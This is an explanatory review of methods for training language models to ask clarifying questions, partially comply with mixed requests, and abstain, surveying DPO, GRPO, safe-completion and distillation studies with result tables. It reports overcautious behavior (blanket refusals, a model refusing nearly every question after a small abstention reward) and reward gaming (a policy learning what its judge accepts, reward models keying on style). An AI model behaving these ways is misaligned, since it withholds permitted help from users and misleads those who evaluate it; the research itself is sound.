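GPT-4o, the judge in this replication, also made at least one questionable choice. When a user asked about history's most effective bank robbers, one response refused with the odd excuse that answering would take an immense amount of research, and the other explained that robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o was following a principle about toxicity and bias, and it preferred the first.

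### Drawing the pool from several models

Sampling from other models is an easy way to add candidates with behaviors the policy rarely shows. If the policy asks a clarifying question in 0.1% of its responses and another model does so in 20%, about 20% of pools with one response from each will contain a clarifying question.

However, models with similar training often lack the same behaviors. All ten models in Su and Cardie's study asked for clarification on fewer than 5% of ambiguous questions. A stronger model may write better answers without being more likely to ask for clarification.

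In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a common method of this kind. For each prompt, they used a Gemini Ultra response as the chosen one and a response from the smaller Gemini Pro as the rejected one, then trained Zephyr-7B on the pairs with DPO. The task was to answer questions about financial tables, and some of the questions needed clarification. For example, a user might ask for a company's total liabilities without specifying a year when the table covers two years.

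The scores here are macro F1 for the choice between asking and answering, which gives equal weight to recognizing when to ask and when to answer. A model that never asks scores at most 50. With data from 50 conversations, ordinary SFT on the dataset's own responses scored 69.0 and the two-model recipe scored 59.4. With 250 conversations, the two scored about the same.

The early result may have been poor because Gemini Ultra scored only 49.4 on the same task, even with ten example conversations in its prompt. The supposedly better responses probably contained few well-timed questions. In many pairs, both models would have answered directly, so the comparison gave Zephyr a training signal about the quality of answers but none about when to ask. Before using another model for candidates, a developer should count how often it shows the behavior.

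### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

Even if the pool contains a good clarifying question, a judge who sees only one turn may prefer a direct answer because it looks more complete. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, addressed both problems. They first created the candidates:

1. They collected several plausible answers to each question, some from human annotators and some from repeated samples of Llama 2.
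2. GPT-4 wrote a clarifying question that would separate these answers.
3. They fine-tuned a model on about 8,000 of these questions.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote six candidate questions for each prompt.

GPT-4 supplied the behavior, but the trained model wrote the candidates that went into the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidates by simulating the rest of the conversation. They created one simulated user for each plausible answer. Each user replied to the clarifying question, and a model then gave a final answer. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

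Suppose three users asking about the tax deadline live in the United States and two live in Britain. "April 15" satisfies three of the five. "Which country do you file in?" satisfies all five if the model knows both dates. "Is this for last year's income?" doesn't reveal the country, so the model would have to guess it and might again satisfy only three. When the system could either answer or ask, it chose the direct answer in a tie. If all five users lived in the United States, it would therefore choose "April 15", since no question could satisfy more of them.

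The table shows how well the final answers matched what different users wanted, as an F1 score out of 100. The systems in the last three rows always ask a question before answering.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT on clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with an ordinary reward model as judge | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
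| The same, then DPO with simulated conversations as judge | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows use the same candidate questions, so the difference between them comes from the judge. The ordinary reward model added little, and for Llama 3 it made the result slightly worse. Simulated conversations added at least 5 points for every model.

Some of the improvement may come from hints in the simulated users' replies. These users knew the answer they wanted, and although Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that stated it outright, the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities. This would help explain why asking also raised scores on questions that had only one answer.

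They also trained models to choose between asking and answering. To get both behaviors into the pool, they took questions from a copy trained only to ask and direct answers from a copy trained only to answer. A developer could add partial compliance to the pool in the same way. Their Llama 2 model asked on 56% of questions, but its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. The training clearly taught models to ask better questions, but there is much less evidence that it taught them when to ask.

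### Pairs that differ in what the model does

Chen and colleagues developed Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT) to teach this choice more directly. Each starting pair contains the dataset's own response, which is preferred, and a rejected response written by Gemini Ultra. If the dataset's response asks a question, Gemini Ultra writes a direct answer. If the dataset's response is an answer, Gemini Ultra writes an unnecessary question.

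During training, the current policy also responds to each prompt, and a classifier labels the response as a question or an answer. If the policy chose the wrong action, its response replaces the loser. If it chose the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation. The policy's side of this conversation becomes the new winner if the final answer is good and the new loser if it isn't. DPO then updates the policy on the revised pair.

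The table shows results on the financial questions with data from 50 conversations. The last column gives the accuracy of final answers in conversations where the model asked a question.

| Training | Choosing when to ask (macro F1) | Answers after a question (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| Gemini Ultra's response over Gemini Pro's | 59.4 | 35.6 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions | 63.2 | 32.8 |
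| ACT with only the starting pairs | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with the policy's own responses added | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT, with simulated conversations | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Contrasting the right action with the wrong one helped, but adding the policy's own responses helped more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the losing responses written by Gemini were too different from what Zephyr would write, which made the comparisons too easy. Simulating the rest of the conversation mainly improved what the model did after it had asked a clarifying question.

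ACT needs reliable labels for when a question is appropriate. It also worked less well on a set of reading-comprehension conversations, where its macro F1 was only 51 to 53, little better than a model that never asks questions can achieve.

### Rewarding when to ask and what to ask

Two methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, which trains a policy with GRPO in conversations with a simulated user. It uses separate rewards for the accuracy of the final answer, when the policy asks questions, and what it asks.

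The first depends on labels in the dataset. On an ambiguous prompt, the policy gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear prompt, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for answering directly.

The second measures how useful the user's reply was. A frozen reference model computes the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the reply and once without it. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, within set limits. Suppose the correct figure has a probability of 20% before the policy asks "Which year?" and 60% after the user replies. The ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3 for a reward of 0.33. If the policy asks "Could you give me more context?" and the user only repeats the request, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero.

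Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn from the version based on Qwen2.5-7B, again using questions about financial tables:

| Rewards in addition to accuracy | Answer F1 | Asked on ambiguous prompts | Asked on clear prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only the reward for when to ask | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the reward for what to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
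| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The reward for when to ask accounts for most of the increase in questions. The policy asked on 26% of clear prompts, which would annoy many users, though versions based on two other models asked on less than 5%. The usefulness reward depends on a competent simulated user. With a simulator of only 3 billion parameters, the policy asked on 46.2% of ambiguous prompts. Only one of the eight replies checked from this simulator matched what the user was supposed to mean.

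Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions, but the fine-tuned model asked none on the 1,952 test prompts. Neither of the extra rewards can teach the model to ask if no response in a group contains a question, because the usefulness reward never applies and every response gets the same reward for when to ask. The model must therefore have asked some questions during training, perhaps because training used a temperature of 1.

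Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, built a benchmark called AskBench and a training method to go with it. They remove important details from ordinary exam questions and keep a list of what they removed. The policy has up to three turns, and a judge model reveals only the details it asks for. The judge also assigns the training rewards:

| Turn | What the policy does | Reward |
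|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

With these rewards, accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33.2% to 61.5% for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B. The model had obtained every missing detail before giving 67.9% of its final answers, up from 21.4%.

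The model also learned to ask questions too often. On a separate set of tasks, it asked questions on 94.1% of the vague ones, up from 64.7%, but answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, down from 100%. The published rates are consistent with a test of only eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A drop is easy to explain, because every training prompt was defective and answering before the last turn always lost 2 points. An obvious improvement would be to mix in complete prompts and reward immediate answers to them.

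Some of the other gains are suspiciously large. On complete medical exam questions, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, almost equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same judge model rewarded the policy during training and graded the tests, so the policy may partly have learned what this judge accepts. But an outside judge also ranked the trained model above the original on the incomplete questions, so the improvement there is probably at least partly real.

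### When the reward model learns to recognize the editor

Suppose a human editor writes every chosen response and the policy writes every rejected one. The developer wants the reward model to learn to reward partial compliance. But the editor may also write shorter sentences, use fewer bullet points and never open with "Great question". Any of these differences would predict the chosen response just as well as partial compliance does, and many are easier to learn.

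During reinforcement learning, a reward model that has learned the editor's style may give a low score to partial compliance in the policy's usual style and a high score to a complete refusal in the editor's style. This danger is realistic, given how strongly the styles of particular language models affected the scores from Fein and colleagues' reward models. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same editor would not reveal the problem, because the style would predict the winner there too.

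A developer can check by scoring four versions of the response to each prompt:

| | Partially complies | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by the editor** | A | B |
| **Written by the policy** | C | D |

If the reward model has learned to reward the behavior, it should score A above B and C above D. The most revealing comparison is between C, which has the behavior but not the editor's style, and B, which has the style but not the behavior. If B usually scores higher, the score depends more on who wrote the response than on what it does.

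The remedy is to break the link between source and quality, for instance by having editors write some of the losing responses. Wang and colleagues did this, for a different reason, in half of their pairs for training an editing model. Each of those pairs contains a good human edit and one whose editor ignored the feedback, so human authorship does not predict the winner. Length still might, because the good edits lengthened the responses by 33 characters on average and the bad ones shortened them by 122. *Constitutional AI* avoids the problem by drawing both responses from the same fine-tuned model.

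### When the policy learns too little from a pair

DPO has no separate reward model to mislead, but it can fit a pair of unfamiliar responses without changing what users see. Suppose the policy answers "April 15" almost every time and asks which country the user means once in a million responses. In the training pair, the chosen response is that clarifying question, and the rejected one is a long, chatty answer from another model, which the policy would also produce once in a million responses.

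Training makes the question a thousand times more likely and the chatty answer a thousand times less likely. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22, and the pair's gradient weight falls to 40% of its initial value. But the policy asks its question in only one of every thousand responses. In nearly all the others it answers "April 15", because that response was not in the pair.

The rejected response should therefore come from the current policy. If "April 15" is the rejected response, the policy can't make it a thousand times less likely without visibly changing its behavior. ACT's results support this, but the policy's samples could replace preferred responses as well as rejected ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better rejected responses.

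Rejecting the usual response is not enough by itself, because most of the probability it loses may go to "January 31", so it makes sense to use SFT on the new responses first. If the policy already asks a question 10% of the time, the question is one of the main alternatives and can gain much of the lost probability.

Zhang and colleagues and *Constitutional AI* both run SFT before the preference comparisons, but neither directly tests what happens without it. Better evidence for this step comes from the experiments in the previous section, such as Gandhi and colleagues' work on Llama. SFT can also lower performance. When Zhao and colleagues used SFT instead of reinforcement learning to teach clarifying questions, the model's score on a set of health conversations fell from 0.526 to 0.247.

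Small edits can make each comparison more informative. Suppose the policy responds to the dog request with "I won't help you hurt the dog" and stops. An editor keeps this sentence and adds the complaint letter after it. The shared opening has the same probability in both responses, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. Training then acts where one response stops and the other goes on to help. If the editor had started with the letter, training would have to overcome the policy's strong tendency to open with a refusal.

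Very similar pairs are the most prone to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely along with the rejected one. Meta added a small SFT term for the chosen response to Llama 3's DPO loss, partly to prevent this. The case for small edits rests mostly on reasoning, because none of these studies compared lightly edited responses with complete rewrites.

Editors can also preserve too much of the original. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on human edits, it often returned the original response unchanged. They suspect copying was an easy way to predict most of the words correctly, since the human edits had left most of the opening text alone. To discourage this, they added pairs in which an unchanged copy loses to a good edit.

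### Sampling again before the next round

A developer who wants to teach partial compliance might start with 500 mixed requests like the one about the dog. Editors add the missing help to the policy's refusals, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on a balanced set of demonstrations that includes the edited responses. Before paying for any comparisons, the developer should sample the fine-tuned policy on new requests.

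If 30 of 300 responses partially comply, the rate is about 10%, so a pool of four responses to a prompt will contain at least one partially compliant response about 34% of the time. Annotators can compare it with the policy's own refusals, which will be in the same style. These pairs no longer need to include the edited responses.

If none of the 300 partially complies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, but even then only about 4% of pools would contain the behavior. The developer should look at what the policy learned before collecting more edits. It may have copied the editors' tone, or it may offer to write the letter without writing it.

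## Prompting the model into the behavior and then removing the prompt

A policy that almost never asks which country a user means may ask often when the prompt tells it to. A developer can add such an instruction during training to make this response common, then remove it afterward. For this to work, training has to make the policy ask even without the instruction.

Suppose the instruction raises the probability that a response contains a clarifying question from 0.1% to 30%. The chance that at least one of eight responses contains one then rises from 0.8% to 94%.

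Keeping the instruction in the prompt permanently would avoid the problem of removing it. But a long instruction uses extra computation every time the model runs, and companies that build on the model will write their own prompts.

The simplest way to remove the instruction is supervised fine-tuning. The developer samples responses from the policy with the instruction in the prompt, deletes the instruction, and trains the policy on the plain prompt paired with each response. These pairs are demonstrations, but the policy wrote the responses itself, so they are already in its own style.

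### How OpenAI trained safe-completions

The best-documented use of this method for something like partial compliance comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that went into GPT-5. (This is a different Yuan from the one who studied string functions.)

OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, and the results could be erratic. For example, the model o3 gave full calculations when a neutrally worded prompt asked for technical details about igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but gave a one-line refusal when a prompt asked for the same details in wording that sounded more suspicious.

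The new training starts with supervised fine-tuning:

1. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or wrongdoing, that has a written policy. OpenAI adds this policy to the prompt, with an instruction to consult it.
2. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. A judge model that can see the policy discards unsafe answers.
4. The policy text comes out again, and the model trains on the original prompt paired with the reasoning and answer.

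The reasoning discusses the policy, so the model also learns to recall the policy when it is no longer in the prompt.

OpenAI had already used these steps for o1 and o3, but with an instruction to either comply or refuse. The new instruction lets the model answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail (a "safe-completion"), or decline with a brief reason and constructive alternatives.

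None of the modes exactly matches partial compliance as described here. A safe-completion gives a less detailed answer, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work, whereas the dog request has one part to complete and another to decline. The definition of a safe-completion also does not require the answer to mention that anything was withheld, though GPT-5's published response to the pyrotechnics question opens by declining to give the firing details. It then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist for equipment vendors.

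### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The next stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models. One scores safety from 0 to 1, with intermediate scores for minor policy violations. The other scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, giving credit for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals as well as for doing what the user asked. The reward is the product of the two scores.

Some invented scores for the dog request show the effect:

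| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Writes the letter and recommends a poison | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Writes the letter and mentions that some garden plants make dogs ill | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Writes the letter and openly declines the rest | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Partial compliance clearly scores highest, as it should. But if the policy samples only the first two kinds of response, this reward still moves it toward blanket refusal. If it also samples the third kind, training favors a mild violation over a perfectly safe refusal.

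To test the method, OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

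Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts on a wider range of topics gave similar results. Safety improved on prompts that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It stayed about the same overall on openly malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on those about wrongdoing. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale.

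That last gain may have little to do with partial compliance. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, and concrete alternatives 3. A model could gain a point or two by adding advice or alternatives to its refusals without completing any acceptable part of a request.

### Was it the examples or the reward?

The controlled comparison changed the response modes and the reward together, so it can't separate their effects. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on wrongdoing to allow more general information. If the refusal-trained model learned from the older policy, that would be a third difference.

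The result may be due largely to the reward. Its helpfulness score is higher for a refusal with reasons than for a bare refusal, and higher still for one with useful alternatives. This partial credit could lead a policy toward fuller help, but the policy might stop at offering to write a complaint letter. Examples of finished letters would let it skip these intermediate steps. Training with the old reward, which depended on whether the model had refused correctly, might then have removed much of what the model learned from the examples.

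Two more training runs would help settle this, one with the new examples and the old reward, and one with the old examples and the new reward. A check that needs less compute is to sample the model after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, and count how often it already partially complies.

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training on examples can have a large effect without any reinforcement learning. A model rewrites a sensitive prompt as a safe one that keeps the user's likely legitimate need, then uses the new prompt to improve its original response. A judge model keeps only the responses that are more helpful than the originals, and the first model trains on these, paired with the original prompts.

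On held-out prompts, the judge rated the trained Llama 3.1 8B more helpful than the original model 89.7% of the time and less helpful 9.1% of the time. It found almost no difference in harmlessness. Five of the seven models tested became significantly more helpful. When the researchers instead trained the models with DPO on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, only the two Llama models became significantly more helpful.

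The same judge selected the training examples and graded the results, although two other judges agreed with it. The grades also do not show whether the responses openly declined anything. A model could learn to answer a safer version of the question without mentioning the change.

The wording of the temporary prompt can greatly affect the results. Simply telling Llama 3.1 8B to assume good intentions made its responses slightly less helpful on one of the two prompt sets. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on refusals they wrote under a steering prompt, reports that a direct instruction to refuse worked better than prompts about risk or intent. A strong instruction can also make the model overapply the behavior. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used a similar method for political prompts and had to add examples of ordinary compliance to offset unnecessary refusals.

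### Starting from part of a solution

A developer can also leave the extra text in place during reinforcement learning. The policy then learns from its own successes and failures with the text present, and the developer hopes it will also improve without the text.

Qu and colleagues developed POPE after ordinary exploration failed on their hard math problems. The method adds the beginning of a human-written solution to the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from it. For each problem, they use the shortest beginning that lets the starting model succeed at least once. If none works, they randomly pick one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

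Half of the training prompts contain this help and half are plain. GRPO rewards correct answers on both, and the model never trains to reproduce the human-written text. The table shows success on the hard problems without help:

| Training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on plain prompts | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% |

The advantage was much larger when the researchers added 1,000 easy problems to the training set. The single-attempt success rate on the hard problems was then 2.2% without the partial solutions and 14.0% with them.

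Imitation worked badly here. After supervised fine-tuning on the full human solutions, the model solved only 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt. When fine-tuned instead on the human-written beginnings followed by its own successful endings, it solved 5.1%. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning made hardly any more of the problems solvable than reinforcement learning alone. Human solutions to hard math problems differ greatly from the way these models reason, so these results are weak evidence against using demonstrations to teach a model to ask a short clarifying question.

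Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a partial solution helps the model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over the earlier steps while it reasons. It therefore practices from points that it might also reach by itself, and once it reaches one of them, it can finish the solution. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any of the partial solution. It then solved more problems when given a partial solution but fewer without one.

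A chat model might benefit less. If the prompt supplies the first line of the complaint to the council and the policy learns to finish the letter, it may still answer the plain prompt with "I'm sorry, but" and never reach the part it was trained to write. An instruction to help with the acceptable part would be better here, because the policy would have to write the opening itself.

### Hints that the model writes for itself

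*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the partial solution with a short hint. The policy sees the full reference solution and writes the hint, a plan that leaves out most of the detail. It then attempts the problem with the hint in the prompt. The method, SAGE, tries the plain prompt first and gives a hint only if every response in the group fails. If they all fail again, it gives a more informative hint.

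A hint that is too strong is also useless, because GRPO learns nothing when every response succeeds. A group of eight responses is most likely to include both successes and failures when each response has a 50% chance of success, which makes the probability of a mixed group 99%. Liao and colleagues also keep generating new hints with the current policy, since the right amount of help changes as the policy improves. In their tests on very hard problems, these hints worked better than fixed hints or hints from a stronger model.

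SAGE increases the probability of successful responses to the prompt *with* the hint. When tested without hints on six benchmarks, models trained with SAGE had higher average scores than those trained with GRPO, by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. These modest gains come from problems that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

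### Learning to follow the hint

Suppose the training prompt for the tax question includes the hint "The user has not said which country." One policy learns to ask whenever a country is missing, while another learns to ask whenever the prompt contains a hint that something is missing. Both earn full reward during training, but only the first still asks once the hint is removed.

*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) calls this the off-context problem. In a simple example from the paper, a policy chooses between a shortcut that works only with the hint and a method that sometimes works with or without it. Training on the hinted prompt teaches the policy to take the shortcut, which is useless on the plain prompt.

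POPE counters this by leaving hints out of half its prompts, and SAGE by withdrawing hints once the policy can succeed without them. Both still rely on skills carrying over from hinted prompts to unhinted ones. A developer might instead sample with the hint and update the policy as if the response had come from the prompt without it. Agrawal and colleagues found that this made training collapse, and Liao and colleagues found it less stable.

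Off-Context GRPO corrects the update. It samples with the beginning of a solution in the prompt, then multiplies each token's contribution by the following ratio:

probability under the plain prompt / probability under the hinted prompt

This is importance sampling, a standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. If the solution's beginning made a token much more likely, the token gets little credit. When the correction is applied to whole responses, without GRPO's limits on each update, it exactly recovers the average update for the plain prompt.

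For a rare behavior, that is a serious drawback as well as an advantage. Suppose the hint raises the probability of a clarifying question from 0.001 to 0.3. The correction multiplies the credit for a question by an average of 0.001/0.3, or 1/300. The policy produces questions far more often, but the average push toward asking is as small as it was without the hint. In practice the correction applies to each token separately, so later words in the question may keep most of their credit. The token that begins the question probably loses the most, although it is the most important one to reinforce.

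The results are consistent with this concern, though not conclusive. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 problems that it had failed 64 times each, and compared the result with their own version of POPE. They did the same with two smaller models, choosing hard problems separately for each. The table shows success on one attempt, without help:

| Model and test | GRPO | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
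|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average of three benchmarks | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 7B, hard training problems | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 3B, average of three benchmarks | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 3B, hard training problems | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 1.5B, average of three benchmarks | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% |
| 1.5B, hard training problems | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Off-Context GRPO has the best benchmark average for every model, but POPE does better on the problems that the starting model could not solve. The difference is large only for the 3B model, and the results for the two smaller models come from single runs. For a developer who wants to add a missing behavior, the hard problems matter more than the benchmarks.

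A chat instruction is also more like a written hint than the start of a solution. When Agrawal and colleagues used fixed written hints, scores on five benchmarks were within 5% of GRPO's, and three were slightly lower.

### A prompt that could not replace fine-tuning

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares a temporary prompt with supervised fine-tuning. The goal was for a model to refuse questions about a chosen subject, such as Stephen King, while still answering similar questions about others, such as J.K. Rowling. The model rarely refused questions about the chosen subject on its own, so reinforcement learning had little to reward.

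The full method first trained the model on example refusals. Another version skipped this step and used a system prompt to tell the model to forget the subject while it sampled responses for reinforcement learning. The scores below are out of 100, and a lower score in the first column means the model revealed less about the subject.

| Training | Knowledge revealed | Naturalness of responses | Related knowledge kept |
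|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71.4 | 65.7 | 85.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a prompt during sampling | 44.2 | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals, then reinforcement learning | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |

Adding the prompt worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, but the model still refused much less reliably than it did with the full method. The prompted version also lost more related knowledge than any other version, so it may have refused too broadly.

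The mismatch between prompted and plain responses is a likely cause, but the choice of reference model may be another. In the full method, the penalty for drifting used the fine-tuned model as its reference, which kept the policy close to a model that already refused. The prompted version had no fine-tuned model. If its reference was the original model, the penalty would have pulled the policy back toward answering.

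### A prompted copy as the teacher

Several papers from 2026 use a prompted copy of the model to teach the unprompted one. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, receives a problem and its solution. The model in training, the student, receives only the problem and writes a response, which the teacher evaluates token by token.

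Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, apply the same idea to system prompts. At each position in the student's response, they compare the probabilities that the student and the prompted teacher give to possible next tokens. Training reduces the difference, without needing a judge or answer key to score the response.

This method has an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning for rare behaviors because the teacher can assign high probability to a token the student did not sample. Suppose the student starts with a date 99.9% of the time and with a clarifying question 0.1% of the time, while the prompted teacher starts with a question 80% of the time. Even if the student writes "April 15," comparing the two models' probabilities for the first token shows that a question was more likely under the prompt.

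The size of this effect on the student depends on the measure of difference. Forward KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability. In the simple policy model from earlier, it gives the question a push of 0.8 − 0.001, or about 0.8. Reverse KL divergence weights each token by the student's probability and gives a push of about 0.008. That is still eight times the expected push from a reward of 1 for asking, and the student gets it from every response.

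Ye and colleagues use the reverse version, computed over the student's 256 most likely tokens, so it could leave out an even rarer opening. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the forward version but caps each token's contribution to the loss at 0.05. In this example, the question's contribution would start at about 5, and it would have no gradient because it is above the cap. For a very rare behavior, it therefore seems safer to start with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses and switch to the student's own responses later.

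Distillation made prompts unnecessary in Ye and colleagues' tests. On a task that included detecting hate speech, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 30.7% without the system prompt and 69.5% with it. After distillation, it scored 83.1% without the prompt. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own responses did about as well on that task, at 83.3%, but scored 71.0% on medical questions, compared with 76.3% for distillation. A smaller model scored 56.8% on medical questions when the teacher was frozen, but only 50.0% when the teacher changed along with the student.

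These tasks had correct answers, and the prompts mostly helped the model find them. None of the prompts introduced a new kind of response, such as asking a question. It is also hard to predict which extra text will make the model a good teacher. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) finds that the best choice of information varies with the model and task, and that more is not always better. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports that the same reference solutions can help or harm, depending on which student responses the teacher evaluates.

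### When the model cannot do it even when told

All these methods need a prompt that gets the model to produce the behavior. Mistral 7B, one of the models Manoranjan and colleagues tested, mostly repeated its original kind of response when told to write a better one. On one set of prompts, the judge found its new responses more helpful 22.9% of the time and less helpful 55.2% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the few good ones did not improve it.

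Success with the prompt doesn't guarantee success without it, either. The larger Mistral 24B wrote more helpful responses when prompted (52.6% better and 30.4% worse on the same prompts), but it also failed to improve after fine-tuning.

Partial compliance is probably the easiest of the three running examples to handle with this approach, because developers can instruct the model to combine two things it already does separately.

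Clarifying questions are harder because the model has to recognize when something is missing. In the database experiment described earlier, models asked for clarification far more often when the prompt correctly labeled a question as ambiguous. A developer with such labels could put them in the temporary prompt, for both clear and ambiguous questions, and fine-tune on the responses with the labels removed. But the trained model would then have to detect the ambiguity itself. If it can't, it may learn to ask for clarification equally often on clear and ambiguous questions.

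Prompting a model to abstain has a similar problem. A model told to admit ignorance when unsure may still invent a name for the village headmaster, and it may claim not to know facts it has learned. Training on those responses would teach it to make both errors without the instruction. The developer could avoid this by first checking what the model knows, as R-Tuning does, and using the instruction only on questions the model gets wrong. Qu and colleagues point out that some math problems require knowledge the model doesn't have, and that instructions and partial solutions may not be enough to solve them. The developer then has to teach the missing knowledge directly.

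## Checking that the new behavior appears where it should

A developer cannot tell from the abstention rate or the average reward whether a model has learned when to abstain or has simply stopped trying to answer. In both cases the model outputs "I don't know" more often than it did before training, and its average reward may rise.

### How a reward of 0.05 ended all the answers

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for replying "not enough information". When the reward for that reply was 0, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it on 1.7% of the test questions and answered 49.3% correctly. When the reward was 0.05, the model gave that reply on 99.9% of them and answered none correctly.

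A correct answer received 20 times the reward of a refusal, so refusing gives a higher average reward only when the chance of being right is below 5%. GRPO probably gave the small reward more influence than this ratio suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 responses in a group of 16 are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of about 3.9, the same as a correct answer would get in its place. An agent that has not yet learned to search will produce many such groups. The researchers had also removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Once all 16 responses in a group are refusals, there is no correct answer to reinforce.

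The collapse did not happen in a model first fine-tuned on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. It refused 23.9% of questions with a fixed reward of 0.2, and only 44.1% even with a reward of 0.8. Changing the training data instead of the reward had equally unpredictable effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the original model refused 52.2% of the test questions and the fine-tuned model refused 1.8%.

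### Why the behavior spreads to other prompts

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show how training on one kind of prompt changes responses to another. Their models judged whether short Python programs were correct. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward on any program. The verdict "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed.

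When the answer "buggy" received about three times as much reward on average as "correct" for buggy programs, the models found more bugs. But the share of correct programs that they called correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the first model only on buggy programs, it called every correct program buggy within 30 steps.

They traced this to the models' gradients. Before reinforcement learning, an update on buggy programs shifted the verdict on correct programs about as much as an update on correct programs did. The model had nearly a single tendency to answer "buggy", which only the correct programs in the training set counteracted. Similarly, a model trained only on tax questions that don't name a country will probably ask "Which country?" even when the user has named one.

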